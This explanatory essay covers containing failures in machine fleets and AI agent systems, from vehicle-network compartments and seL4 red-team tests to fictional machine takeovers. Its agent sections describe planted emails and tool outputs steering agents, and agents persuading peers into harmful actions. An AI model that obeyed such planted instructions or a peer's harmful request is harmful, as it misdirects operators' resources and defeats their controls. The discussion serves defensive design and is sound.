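A machine that waits for a failed neighbour can fail too. Sam Newman worked on a used-vehicle website that passed some requests to older systems. The system for caravans began accepting connections without ever answering. The website waited 30 seconds before giving up on each request, and each waiting request held one of a limited set of connections. Soon no connections were left, even for customers looking for motorbikes. Customers reloaded the page, which added more requests. The site usually had 30 to 60 requests in progress, but the number rose to more than 800 and the whole site went down.

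Suppose such a site has 100 connections and receives four caravan requests a second. If each request holds a connection for 30 seconds, the requests need 120 connections, so the site runs out after 25 seconds. If the site gives up on each request after one second, they need only four. The engineers could also give caravan requests a separate pool of 20 connections, leaving 80 for everything else, however slow the caravan system became. Sam Newman's team separated its connections in this way.

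The team also added circuit breakers. A breaker counts failed calls to another system and, once there are too many, refuses further calls immediately, so the caller doesn't have to wait and the failing system has time to recover. After a pause, the breaker usually lets a few calls through to test whether the system is working again.

Breakers can also make a failure worse. If a dispatch server can still send maps but not jobs, the failed job requests may open a robot's breaker and cut off the maps too. When many robots' breakers open and close together, the load on an overloaded server drops suddenly to nothing and then surges back. Sam Newman cites the engineer Marc Brooker's advice to use breakers only for retries, or to give each caller a limited allowance of retries instead.

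Load shedding, in which a server rejects requests it cannot handle, deals with overload more directly. Sam Newman believes it would have kept the vehicle site running.

### Releasing updates in stages

A staged release divides a network by when machines receive an update. The maker sends the update to a small group first, watches those machines, and continues only if they work normally. The number of machines exposed to a fault depends on how large the first group is, how long the maker takes to detect the fault, and how quickly the release expands.

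Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots and increases the number running new software tenfold every 24 hours. The table shows how many robots have received a faulty update by the time the maker detects the fault.

| Fault detected after | All at once | First group of 1,000 | First group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 30 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 54 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

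Using a smaller first group reduces the number of machines exposed only if the maker detects the fault before the release reaches everyone. This method would have suited the CrowdStrike fault well, because the fault crashed computers almost at once. If the company had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited two hours, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than 8 million.

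Rare faults take longer to find in a small group. If a fault affects one robot in 1,000 each day, 100 robots have about a 10% chance of showing it on the first day, and 1,000 robots have a 63% chance. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the maker needs about 3,000 robot-days, or 30 days with 100 robots and three days with 1,000. But a rare fault does less damage at first. Even if all 10,000 robots had it, only about ten would fail each day. A sensible plan might start with a very small group for a few hours, to catch severe faults, and then test a larger one for several days.

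Some faults appear only when many machines behave the same way. A trial of Waymo's confirmation rule on 1% of the 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout would have involved eight cars, far too few to overload the remote assistants. Waymo would have had to simulate requests from the whole fleet to find that fault.

### How large may a compartment be?

For road vehicles, the size of a safe compartment depends partly on how many stopped cars a city can tolerate. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) calculated how many stopped cars would block whole streets in Manhattan. They assumed that an attack would stop many cars at once, at random places.

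On a two-lane road, two stopped cars side by side leave no room to pass. The researchers assume that another car cannot get between them if their centres are less than 14 metres apart along the road. For two cars at random positions on a road of length L, the chance of this is

a = (14/L) × (2 − 14/L).

If each lane contains k stopped cars, there are k² pairs that could block the road. Treating the pairs as independent, the chance that at least one does so is

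P = 1 − (1 − a)^(k²).

On a one-kilometre, two-lane road, the chance a that a given pair of stopped cars, one in each lane, blocks the road is 2.8%. With six stopped cars in each lane there are 36 such pairs, and the chance that the road is blocked is about 64%. Blocking a three-lane road takes a row of three cars, so the formula uses a² instead of a and k³ instead of k², where k is the number of stopped cars in each lane. With six in each lane, the chance falls to 15%. The formula closely matched the researchers' traffic simulations and calculations from the recorded positions of real drivers.

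Vivek and colleagues then blocked streets on a map of Manhattan according to these chances. The street network broke into disconnected pieces at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, which is about 10% of the cars that would fit on the roads, or about 30% of the cars in moderate traffic. Emergency vehicles would have trouble with fewer stopped cars. Georgia Tech's press release *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) puts that threshold at 20% of cars in moderate traffic and 10% at rush hour.

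The four largest carmakers each accounted for about 10% of registered vehicles. If attackers stopped every car made by one of them at rush hour, the chance of breaking up the city's road network would be over 40%, and if they stopped the cars of two, it would be over 95%. The researchers therefore propose dividing the cars' communications among 20 separate networks, each with 5% of the connected cars. An attack on any one of these would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the road network.

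On these figures, a city that accepts a 10% chance of break-up after a successful attack should keep each compartment to about 5% of all cars. If 40% of cars were connected, eight compartments would be enough. The limit has to hold at rush hour, because an attacker can choose when to strike.

Using 20 networks might not make a break-up rarer. Suppose each network has a 1% chance of being hacked each year, regardless of size. One network for all cars would give about a 1% yearly chance of a break-up. Twenty networks would be hacked 20 times as often, and if each attack had a 10% chance of breaking up the city, the yearly chance would be about 2%. The division reduces the yearly risk only if each attack's chance of breaking up the city is below 5%, or if smaller networks are hacked less often. It would still greatly reduce the number of cars that one attack could stop.

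The threshold of 13 cars is uncertain. The formula treats every single-lane street as blocked as soon as any car in the city stops, even one on another street, which makes Manhattan look more fragile than it is. But the main calculation leaves out the traffic that builds up behind the stopped cars, which makes the city look more robust.

The failure of one compartment could block traffic in a neighbourhood even if the city as a whole keeps moving. In simulations of Manhattan, 2,500 stopped cars usually left more than 95% of street connections open, but in one simulation they blocked over 70% of the roads just south of Central Park. Waymo already has about 4,000 driverless cars across all its cities, so a single company could soon have 2,500 in one city.

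An attacker who can choose where cars stop would need fewer of them. Vivek (2020), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, studied morning trips in Boston, using routes inferred from mobile-phone records. One junction carried 10% of the fastest routes, and the busiest 5% of junctions carried almost 80%. In his model, jams spread from the blocked junctions and filled half the city with stopped cars within two to four hours. Real jams would probably spread more slowly, because the model sends every car with a blocked route into the jam, whereas many real drivers would turn back. Even so, because routes are so concentrated, a limit on the number of cars is not enough. Cars could also have a built-in rule, which no server can override, to clear major junctions before stopping.

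The best way to assign cars to compartments depends on the failure. If each compartment covers one district, an attack on it stops every connected car there and may block the whole district. If each compartment's cars are spread across the city, the same attack stops one connected car in 20 everywhere, and most streets stay open. But cars from different compartments would then constantly pass one another, which would help a worm spread between them by short-range radio unless they rejected each other's messages.

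### Boundaries for AI agents

AI agents also need compartments, but their boundaries are harder to draw because instructions and information arrive in the same text. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research published up to June 2026 and identifies five boundaries. The examples in the table apply them to the delivery company whose agents read emails and book vans.

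| Boundary | What should stay separate | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | A user's request and the operator's rules | A customer's message persuades the agent to ignore its spending limit |
| Agent and tool | A tool's output and the agent's instructions | A route planner returns a hidden order, and the agent obeys |
| Agent and execution | A plan and the action itself | The agent writes code that opens stored passwords, and the code runs unchecked |
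| Agent and agent | One agent's contribution and another's authority | The email agent orders 50 vans through the booking agent, though it has no right to |
| System and environment | Outside content and trusted instructions | An agent treats a sentence in a supplier's email as a command |

Information has to cross all these boundaries for the agents to be useful. Jing and colleagues therefore propose giving each connection a contract that sets out how far the receiver may trust incoming information, what authority that information carries, which capabilities it can use and what stored information it can change. A violation occurs only when something exceeds its contract. For example, the email agent may report that a depot has closed but may not order vans.

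One way to classify a failure is by the first boundary it breaches, treating later breaches as spread. Suppose a planted email tells the company to send all parcels to the south depot. The email agent accepts this as an instruction, which breaches the boundary with the environment. It then saves the instruction in the shared notes, the booking agent obeys it, and the vans go to the wrong place. A check just before booking would stop the vans but leave the instruction in the notes, where another agent could find it a week later. The company would also need to trace the note to its source and delete the note.

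Jing and colleagues argue that the system's structure should enforce these boundaries, because written instructions to the model are not enough. An aircraft computer confines each program to its own memory in case the program is faulty, and a company's safeguards should likewise work even when an agent fails to recognise a deception. The email agent could run without access to the booking system and send only a form with three fields: depot, date, and open or closed. An ordinary program would reject anything else, so the form could not carry a planted order to reveal passwords.

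The form could still carry a false report that the north depot is closed, so the company would have to check such reports against the depot's records. The company could also limit the damage by requiring a person to approve any change that affects more than a few vans.

Researchhave studied some of these boundaries much more than others. Jing and colleagues found fairly mature tests for attacks by users and through outside content, but less systematic work on isolation between agents, checks before actions, and recovery of corrupted memory. Many tests cover only one boundary at a time. A system could pass separate tests for reading emails and booking vans but still fail if a summary drops the "outside source" label from a planted instruction, which then reaches the booking agent as a trusted note.

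## Does isolation hold, and what does it cost?

Compartments help only if their boundaries hold under attack. One of the most demanding tests of this came in February 2017, when a Boeing helicopter flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack from malicious software that testers had placed on board. The flight was part of HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

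### An attack from inside a helicopter

The Unmanned Little Bird is a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its flight computer flies the aircraft, and its mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. DARPA hired a red team, professional hackers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team broke into the original version within an hour. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

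Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer on seL4, a small kernel that keeps partitions apart. They first moved all the old software into one virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a single partition. That added no security, because the parts could still reach one another. Next, they split the software into several partitions with limited connections and rewrote the most important parts in a language that prevents common memory errors. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux in its own partition and assumed attackers could take it over.

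DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team spent six weeks trying to break into the new version and failed. DARPA then gave the team control of the camera partition. The team had full administrator rights there, as well as all the code and documentation, but could not break out of the partition.

The flight tests included two attacks from on board. In one, a compromised device in a USB socket, normally used for recording data, released a virus that tried to spread through the mission computer and disable the camera. In the other, malicious code in the camera software tried to change the helicopter's route and send it into simulated forbidden airspace. The attackers compromised some subsystems, but neither attack reached its goal.

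The accounts disagree on who was flying, but this does not affect the security result. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions a safety pilot who never touched the controls, whereas DARPA describes two test pilots at the controls. A bigger limitation is that all three accounts come from people who funded or built the system. However, Cofer and colleagues quote the final report of the red team, which found no breach of isolation in the verified components and called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack".

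### What the proof covers

A failed attack shows only that those attackers, with those methods, could not get through. The developers of seL4 also proved mathematically that whole classes of attack cannot work. They used a computer to check a proof that the kernel's 10,000 lines of code do exactly what its specification describes. Under seL4, a program can use memory or send a message only if it holds a permission to do so. Further proofs establish three properties of a correctly configured system:

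- No program can gain more authority than the system's policy allows.
- No program can change data that the policy does not let it change.
- No program can learn about another without permission, except possibly from timing.

Suppose the policy allows the camera software only to send messages to the program that manages the mission. An attacker who controls the camera can send that program any message, but cannot alter its code or stored route.

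A compromised camera could still send false messages, such as reporting a clear landing site where there is a building, so the mission program has to check what it receives. According to the final report of the HACMS aircraft team (2017), the proofs for the communication code assume valid code at both ends, so they do not cover messages from an untrusted partition such as the camera's. Those messages need extra checks.

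The proofs also leave out several other things.

| Outside the proofs | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How long operations take | A program might infer another's secrets from delays |
| Processors other than single-core ARM chips, for the communication code | The proofs may not hold on them |
| The helicopter's flight computer | It ran a commercial operating system without such proofs, so the mission computer had to shield it |
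| Radio jamming | The helicopter could lose contact with the ground |
| A stolen operator's identity | The helicopter would obey the thief |
| The security of the helicopter as a whole | Engineers argued for it informally from the proofs about its parts |

DARPA writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* states that the tools did not yet provide an overall proof of system security.

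The test also concerned isolation inside one machine. In a fleet of 100 such helicopters, every mission computer would run the same kernel, so a flaw in the kernel would be a common cause of failure. The proofs make such a flaw much less likely, but they would not stop someone who stole a fleet manager's login from sending all 100 helicopters the same order.

### Tests since the helicopter flight

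According to the seL4 project's website, DARPA took the programme's quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, to the hacker convention DEF CON in 2021 and challenged participants to steal it, and they failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that hackers used the camera to break into a quadcopter with conventional software, overwrote the encryption keys that protected its radio commands, and flew it to their own base. A public challenge is a weaker test than six weeks with the full source code, but it brought in new attackers.

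More recently, *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) proposed adding the kernel to existing drones, together with monitors that check their behaviour during operation. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its software for coordinating several drones, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. The drones completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included real hardware. This showed that the software works inside a partition, but not that the partition would survive an attack. Because the software ran in a single virtual machine, the boundary around it would not protect its parts from one another.

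No comparable attack test on a whole robot fleet or a team of AI agents appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The helicopter result is therefore strong evidence that partitions inside a computer hold, but much weaker evidence that compartments between machines do, because there an attack can also spread through people, radio links and shared services.

### Ways around a boundary

Designers may overlook something that two compartments share. In the conventional quadcopter, the camera software could reach the keys that protected the flight commands, although filming and steering look like separate jobs. The verified version moved the keys to a separate encryption component, and the camera software could only exchange messages with it.

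People also add connections because they are useful. Cofer and colleagues list convenient diagnostics, software updates and ease of use among the reasons makers put vehicles on networks. Suppose a technician links two sealed groups of delivery robots so that she can read all their battery levels from one desk. If a large outbreak affects 58% of one group and each link has a 15% chance of transmitting the fault from an affected robot, the fault would spread to the other group about 9% of the time with one link between two robots, and about 60% of the time with ten such links.

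The strictest compartment is an air gap, where a computer has no network connection. But the computer still needs new software and data, which somebody has to carry in. The ACM blog post *Minding the Air Gap* describes how the Stuxnet virus of 2010 used this route. It installed itself from USB drives, so it could reach industrial control systems that were not connected to the Internet.

Suppliers and staff can also bring malicious code across the gap, knowingly or not. CPS-VO's article *Mind the Air Gap* cites a US government allegation that Russian hackers entered isolated control-room networks at American electricity companies between 2016 and 2018. It also describes laboratory experiments in which isolated computers leaked data through physical effects such as heat and sound. Those computers had to be infected first, so for most operators the people and devices that cross the gap are a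 more practical concern.

An air gap can still be worth having because it removes the attacker's easiest route and leaves only fewer, slower ones. A robot that receives its software by hand once a month gives an intruder far fewer opportunities than one that is always online. The operator has to inspect whatever is loaded, much as the helicopter's mission program checks messages from the camera.

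### When persuasion crosses the boundary

AI agents can spread a failure through a technical weakness or by persuading one another to act. A company might block the first route by giving each group of agents its own passwords and servers, but still let all the agents exchange messages. Nagaraj and Lee show that this technical separation no longer caps an outbreak if the failure can spread through persuasion alone.

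Suppose a fleet of 1,000 agents has sixteen technical compartments and a technical branching ratio of 2. If failures could spread only through technical routes, an outbreak from one starting point would affect about 50 agents. Now suppose each agent can also write to ten others anywhere in the fleet, and each recipient has a 15% chance of accepting a harmful request. Persuasion then has a branching ratio of 1.5, and a large outbreak reaches at least 58% of the fleet. Doubling the number of technical compartments would not lower this minimum, because agents could still send messages across them.

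This minimum holds even if persuaded agents pass on only the persuasion. If they also pass on the technical compromise, the compartments can fail under weaker persuasion too. At a ratio of 0.8, for example, persuasion alone would die out, but the 50 agents affected in the first compartment would persuade about 40 others, nearly all in different compartments, and each of those could start a new technical outbreak.

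Technical security measures do little to reduce persuasion. Using different models may not help much either, because a convincing excuse is written for a task that several models may share, whereas an attack on one program's code often fails on another. Nagaraj and Lee suggest marking where each instruction came from, preventing a peer's request from carrying its owner's authority, and limiting which agents may write to each other.

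The true acceptance rate, meaning how often one agent would obey another's harmful request, is unknown. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), who swapped the colours that marked good and bad news for trading agents but left the stated odds unchanged. About a quarter of the agents' decisions became outright errors. The experiment shows that presentation can sway an agent, but it does not measure the acceptance rate.

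Agents may also fail together because they face the same situation, even if they share no model or server. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, each agent's harm is its own error plus a fraction λ of the average harm caused by its peers. The average harm across the fleet is then the average error divided by 1 − λ. If λ is 0.1 on a normal day, the average harm is about 1.1 times the average error. If agents copy one another more in a crisis and λ rises to 0.6, it is 2.5 times the average error.

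Separate groups help only if they do not all face the crisis at once. In the simulations, the gap between worst-case and average harm was about 80% smaller with 16 independent groups than with one, and about 90% smaller with 64. A citywide emergency would affect every group, however many there were. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ under stress a conjecture, and it needs to be tested experimentally before anyone designs a fleet around it.

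### What a divided fleet gives up

Inside one computer, isolation can have little effect on performance, but it can take a lot of engineering work. According to DARPA, the helicopter's test pilots noticed no difference. For the quadcopter, researchers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* notes that smaller partitions require more communication between them and more redesign. Some small flight computers also lack the hardware that separates programs' memory. The quadcopter's flight computer had to rely on application code that was safe by construction, according to the aircraft team's final report.

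Isolating groups of machines from one another can prevent them from sharing extra work. The hypothetical fleet of 100 delivery robots carries 900 parcels in its busiest hour, and its weakest robot can carry ten. Suppose a street festival raises demand in one of four districts from 225 parcels to 300. An undivided fleet would carry 9.75 parcels per robot and deliver everything. If the fleet is divided by district, the 25 robots in the busy district can safely carry only 250 parcels, so the operator must turn away 50 even though the other three districts have room for 75 more.

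The operator can buy spare capacity instead. Each district needs about 28 robots to survive five breakdowns on a normal day, which makes 112 in total. The undivided fleet survives ten breakdowns with 100 robots. Four independent districts also need eight dispatch servers, whereas an undivided fleet can run on one server and a backup.

Robots in different districts also stop sharing true information. If one district's robots discover a flooded underpass, robots in other districts must find it themselves or wait for a person to confirm the report. The operator could let some map corrections through after checking them, which would restore part of the benefit of sharing but make the check a target for attackers.

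Delaying updates between districts limits the damage from a bad update, but it also delays good ones. If a security repair goes to one district a day, 75 robots remain vulnerable on the first day, 50 on the second and 25 on the third. An operator might therefore release an urgent repair faster than a new feature, and accept a greater risk that the repair contains a mistake.

Complete isolation makes repairs slower still. At 15 minutes per robot, a technician needs 25 working hours to update 100 disconnected robots by hand. The technician also plugs the same USB drive into every robot, so an infected drive could carry malware into all the compartments that the air gaps were meant to separate.

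### How much connection is best?

Some connection between networks can make both safer. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2012), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied a model in which each node collects units of load until it is full, then passes one unit to each neighbour. This can fill some neighbours, which then do the same, causing a cascade. In the model, adding some links between two isolated networks reduced the largest cascades in each, but adding too many increased them.

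Links help at first because an overloaded network can pass some of its load to a neighbour with spare capacity. But they also let cascades spread in from the neighbour. Each new link also increases how much load the nodes can hold, so the combined system can build up more load to feed a large cascade.

An invented example shows why these effects produce a best number of links. Suppose an isolated network has ten large cascades of its own per decade, and k links to a neighbour reduce this to 10/(1 + k). Each link also brings in 0.4 cascades per decade.

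| Links | Cascades that start at home | Cascades from the neighbour | Total per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

The first link prevents five cascades, but the fifth would prevent only about 0.33 and bring in 0.4, so four links is best here. The best number depends on how often the neighbour has trouble and how much it can absorb, so four may not be best elsewhere.

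The argument applies to links that carry load, such as power lines or an agreement to share parcels. It does not justify linking machines that might infect each other, because passing malicious code to a neighbour does not remove it from the first robot. An operator could therefore let districts share deliveries through a server that transfers only jobs, and keep their software and map corrections separate.

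### Containing failures without cutting links

The arrangement of links can matter as much as their number. *Network isolators inhibit failure spreading in complex networks* (Kaiser, Latora and Witthaut, 2021) proves that a pattern of links called a network isolator lets power or water pass between two networks but stops a broken line in one from changing the flows inside the other.

The principle is easier to follow in a model of water pipes, where the flow through a pipe equals its capacity multiplied by the difference in pressure between its ends. Suppose junctions A and B in the west are each connected to both C and D in the east by pipes of capacity 1. The pressures are 10 at A, 6 at B, 4 at C and 5 at D. C receives 6 units from A and 2 from B, for a total of 8. D receives 5 from A and 1 from B, for a total of 6.

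Now a pipe breaks somewhere in the west, and the pressure at A rises to 14 while B stays at 6, so their average rises by 2. If every pressure in the east also rises by 2, C receives 8 units from A and none from B, for the same total of 8 as before. D receives 7 from A and sends 1 to B, for a net 6, also the same as before. The pressure differences within the east haven't changed, so no flow there changes.

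With only two pipes, from A to C and from B to D, the rise at A would affect C but not D. The pressure difference between C and D would change, and so would the flows in the east.

The capacities need not be equal, but they must be in proportion. If a₁ and a₂ are the capacities from A to C and D, and a₃ and a₄ those from B to C and D, the condition is

a₁ × a₄ = a₂ × a₃.

For larger isolators, the table of capacities between the two networks must have rank 1, which means all its rows are multiples of one another. The east then responds only to a weighted average of the pressures in the west.

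Kaiser and colleagues tested the idea on a computer model of the Scandinavian power grid, with 269 nodes and 370 lines. In the original layout, one failed line in western Norway started a cascade that spread to other areas. They then redesigned two Norwegian substations in the model as an isolator, which required an additional overhead line. The cascade no longer spread beyond western Norway, and the grid stayed connected.

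The complete protection depends on several conditions:

- The flow must depend on differences in pressure or a similar quantity. The effect does not appear in models that reroute traffic along the shortest path, such as Motter and Lai's.
- The relationship must be linear. In a more realistic calculation for the British grid, an isolator reduced the disturbance about a hundredfold but did not remove it.
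- The capacities must match the condition. Small errors weaken the protection gradually.
- The failure must be a broken link inside one network, with all supplies and demands unchanged.

Kaiser and colleagues also found that both very weak and very strong connections between two networks limited the spread of a disturbance. Brummitt and colleagues found that a moderate amount of connection was best, but the two studies measure different things. Kaiser and colleagues measure how much one broken link disturbs flows in the other network. Brummitt and colleagues count large cascades, so their results also reflect the cascades that a network avoids by sending load to its neighbour.

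An isolator might help protect the electricity supply to a robot fleet's charging depots, but it could not contain malicious code or false messages. The proof also does not cover a failure like the Iberian blackout, in which power plants disconnected. When a plant stops, other plants have to replace its output, and if they are on the far side of the isolator, the flows there must change.

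## How do stories explain a machine takeover?

In thrillers and science fiction, one fault or one enemy often turns thousands of machines against people at once. The writer has to explain how the machines act together. Some writers give them a shared grievance, and others have a single mind control them all. In other stories, a breakdown spreads among the machines like a disease, or an enemy gets into a network they all use. The plots of several of these stories depend on whether machines are connected or kept apart, a choice that operators of real fleets also face.

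### A shared grievance

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. Its robots are artificial living workers that an island factory sells around the world as labourers and soldiers. At first they obey any order. In one war, robot soldiers kill more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on their commander's orders.

In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, no signal or central computer links the robots. The factory's scientist, Dr Gall, has made some of them more sensitive than the rest. One of these, Radius, refuses to work because he wants to be "master over people". In David Wyllie's translation, Gall mentions that a firm in Le Havre bought another altered robot, Damon. The first robot organisation then forms in Le Havre, so Damon may have started it.

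The robots organise much as human revolutionaries would. They seize firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. Their manifesto tells every robot to kill all humans, spare the factories and go back to work. It reaches the island as bales of leaflets, the only cargo on the mail boat. Before they discover this, the factory's directors celebrate the boat's exactly punctual arrival because they take it as proof that people are still in charge.

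Before Domin, the factory's director, reads the leaflet, he plans to divide the robots into what are in effect compartments. He wants a factory in every country, each making "National Robots" with their own colour and language. Robots from different factories could not understand one another, and people would encourage them to hate one another. This would keep a manifesto from spreading between robots that speak different languages, but only by creating permanent hostility between groups of robots, some of them armed.

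Čapek felt that critics paid too much attention to the robots. He replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to the online guide *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about intelligent machines, similarly argues that uprising stories reflect much older accounts of intelligent people whom others used as tools, and are not about the technology (quoted in Henrickson's 2020 review of the essay collection *AI Narratives*).

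### One controlling mind

If a central computer controls all the machines, only that computer has to turn against people. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other's country, and the governments reconnect them. The two computers then act as one. The mountain also keeps out Colossus's designers, who never regain control.

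In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future briefly explains that the military connected a defence computer, Skynet, to everything and trusted it to run everything. Skynet became intelligent, judged all people to be a threat and started a nuclear war. The human resistance defeated it by smashing its defence grid. As a last resort, Skynet sent a killer robot back in time to kill the mother of the resistance's leader. The robot has no contact with Skynet, so defeating the central computer does not stop it.

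In the film *I, Robot* (2004), a machine takeover spreads through a network connection. The newest household robots stay connected to their maker, US Robotics, for daily updates. The company's central computer, VIKI, uses this connection to take control of them, and a red light in each robot's chest shows when it is under VIKI's control. VIKI does not control the older robots, which try to protect people and are destroyed by the new ones. When the heroes destroy VIKI, the surviving robots immediately stop attacking.

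The robots follow laws, borrowed from Isaac Asimov's stories, that forbid them to harm people or let people come to harm. VIKI concludes that people are so dangerous to themselves that she must take away their freedom to protect them, and she does not think this breaks the laws. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls Asimov's laws "a storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them.

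### Breakdowns that spread like a disease

*Westworld* (1973), written and directed by Michael Crichton, is set in a holiday resort where guests live among humanlike robots in three historical worlds. The robots begin to break down more often than the staff expected. The chief supervisor says the pattern resembles an infectious disease spreading from one part of the resort to the next. A colleague finds it hard to believe that machines could have a disease. The supervisor replies that these are not ordinary machines, because computers designed some of their parts and the staff do not know exactly how they work.

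Viewers never learn whether anything passes from robot to robot, or what it might be. A design flaw that appeared at different times in different robots could produce the same records. The staff can see a pattern in the records but cannot tell how the problem spreads, if it does, so they do not know which connection to cut.

When the robots start killing guests, the staff switch off the resort's power to stop them. This locks the doors of the control room, where the staff suffocate, while the robots keep running on stored charge.

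### An enemy inside a shared network

The 2003 remake of *Battlestar Galactica* begins with a surprise attack by the Cylons, robots that humans built and later fought in a war. The humans' newer warships have networked computers and a common navigation program, and a Cylon agent has hidden a backdoor in that program. The Cylons use it to shut down whole squadrons of fighters and cripple large warships, then destroy the human colonies with nuclear weapons.

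The Galactica is an old warship about to become a museum. A guide shows visitors its corded telephones and manual valves, and explains that its designers feared an enemy who could break into any computer. New America's *Cybersecurity Awareness for the Masses, Part III* (2018) quotes him as saying "we looked backward for protection." The ship's commander, William Adama, has also forbidden networking its computers. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Colonial Computer History*, a fan-written account, the Galactica received the corrupted program like every other ship, but the crew had never loaded it because it needed a network.

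This isolation protects the Galactica from the computer attack but not from missiles. One hits the ship and starts fires that threaten its fuel lines. The second-in-command, Saul Tigh, opens the burning section to space, which puts out the fires but kills 85 of the crew there. The survivors then escort a fleet of civilian ships to safety.

The story so far favors keeping computers apart, but the 2005 episode "Scattered" shows a risk of doing so. The Galactica's crew regularly recalculates where the fleet would jump in an emergency and sends the coordinates to the other ships. One day they update their own copy but forget to send it. When a Cylon warship appears, the Galactica jumps to one place and the civilians to another. Adama is unconscious after a shooting, so Tigh has to find almost 48,000 people.

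Battlestar Wiki's *Scattered* recounts an episode in which the crew can work out where the fleet went only by returning to the place they left, where the Cylons are waiting. With separate computers, the calculation would take 12 hours, and the ship could not survive that long. Lieutenant Gaeta proposes cutting the time to 10 minutes by linking the computers for navigation, faster-than-light jumps, damage control and weapons. Captain Kelly objects that this breaks Adama's rule and would expose the ship to a Cylon virus. Gaeta offers to protect the link with a series of firewalls, programs that block unwanted traffic, and Tigh agrees because he has no better option.

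Gaeta builds five firewalls, which need to last about two minutes each. For a 12-hour calculation, each would have needed to last nearly two and a half hours. Once the ship returns, a Cylon fighter transmits a virus that quickly gets through the first firewall. The second fails when the calculation is half finished, and the third and fourth fail soon after. The calculation finishes with one firewall left, and Gaeta pulls out the cable. According to the wiki's reading of his screen, the last firewall fails at that moment. The ship jumps again and finds the fleet.

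It is not obvious why cables between computers inside the ship would let in a virus from outside. Battlestar Wiki, a fan site, suggests that the main computer normally handles radio messages and can resist an attack hidden in them. Once the crew connected the other computers to it, the same signals could reach machines with weaker defences. The episode does not confirm this.

The virus remains after the cable is removed. It soon shuts down systems around the ship, and the crew wrongly believe they have cleaned it out. According to Battlestar Wiki, it reappears weeks later, having learned the ship's weaknesses in the meantime. It could now release the ship's air or fire the ship's guns at the civilians. The crew have to erase every computer and restore it from copies made before the war, which leaves the ship defenceless for several minutes. Those copies are safe because nobody had used them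 since the Cylons attacked.

The Cylons share a weakness too. Hundreds of their fighters approach while the computers are blank. A Cylon prisoner helping the crew alters the virus and broadcasts it back, disabling all the fighters.

The crew's decision to connect the computers is easy to defend, because the alternatives were to abandon the fleet or wait 12 hours under attack. They limited the risk by linking only four computers and cutting the link as soon as they could, but the ten-minute connection led to weeks of trouble. Natasha Cohen, a cybersecurity fellow quoted by New America, sees a conflict between security and convenience in the opening attack. The crew in "Scattered" faced a harder choice, because they needed the connection to survive.

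*Star Trek: Picard* (2023) also brings back a ship from a museum. Starfleet, the space force of humans and their allies, introduces Fleet Formation, a system that lets all its ships act as one in an emergency. *Somehow, 'Star Trek: Picard' is one of the best depictions of the state of cybersecurity* (Forno, 2023) describes how the Borg, a collective of part-human, part-machine drones, take over this system and turn the fleet against Earth. The museum ship, the old Enterprise-D, is the only major warship outside their control, because it was never connected.

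The Borg also need the crews. For years, hidden agents have been tampering with the transporters, which move people from place to place, so that the devices alter some passengers' DNA. When the attack begins, the Borg activate thousands of these people as drones. The network gives the Borg control of the ships, and the altered crew members stop anyone on board from taking them back. Forno, a cybersecurity researcher, compares the tampering to malicious code hidden in a product before the customer receives it.

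In *Leave the World Behind* (2023), two families try to make sense of a cyberattack that has crippled the United States. One family tries to drive away and finds the road blocked by dozens of wrecked white Teslas. More driverless Teslas arrive, and the mother has to dodge them as they crash into the pile. InsideEVs' *A Cybersecurity Firm On THAT Tesla Scene* notes that the film strongly implies the attackers have taken control of the cars remotely, but that viewers never learn exactly what happened. The scene works without an explanation because the families don't have one either. The attackers could have used the maker's servers, as Jason Hughes did to reach real Teslas in 2017, or planted the commands in an earlier update.

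### Collapse without a revolt

Machines can destroy people without turning against them. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, light and conversation by screen. One part of the Machine, the Mending Apparatus, repairs the rest, and nobody alive understands the whole.

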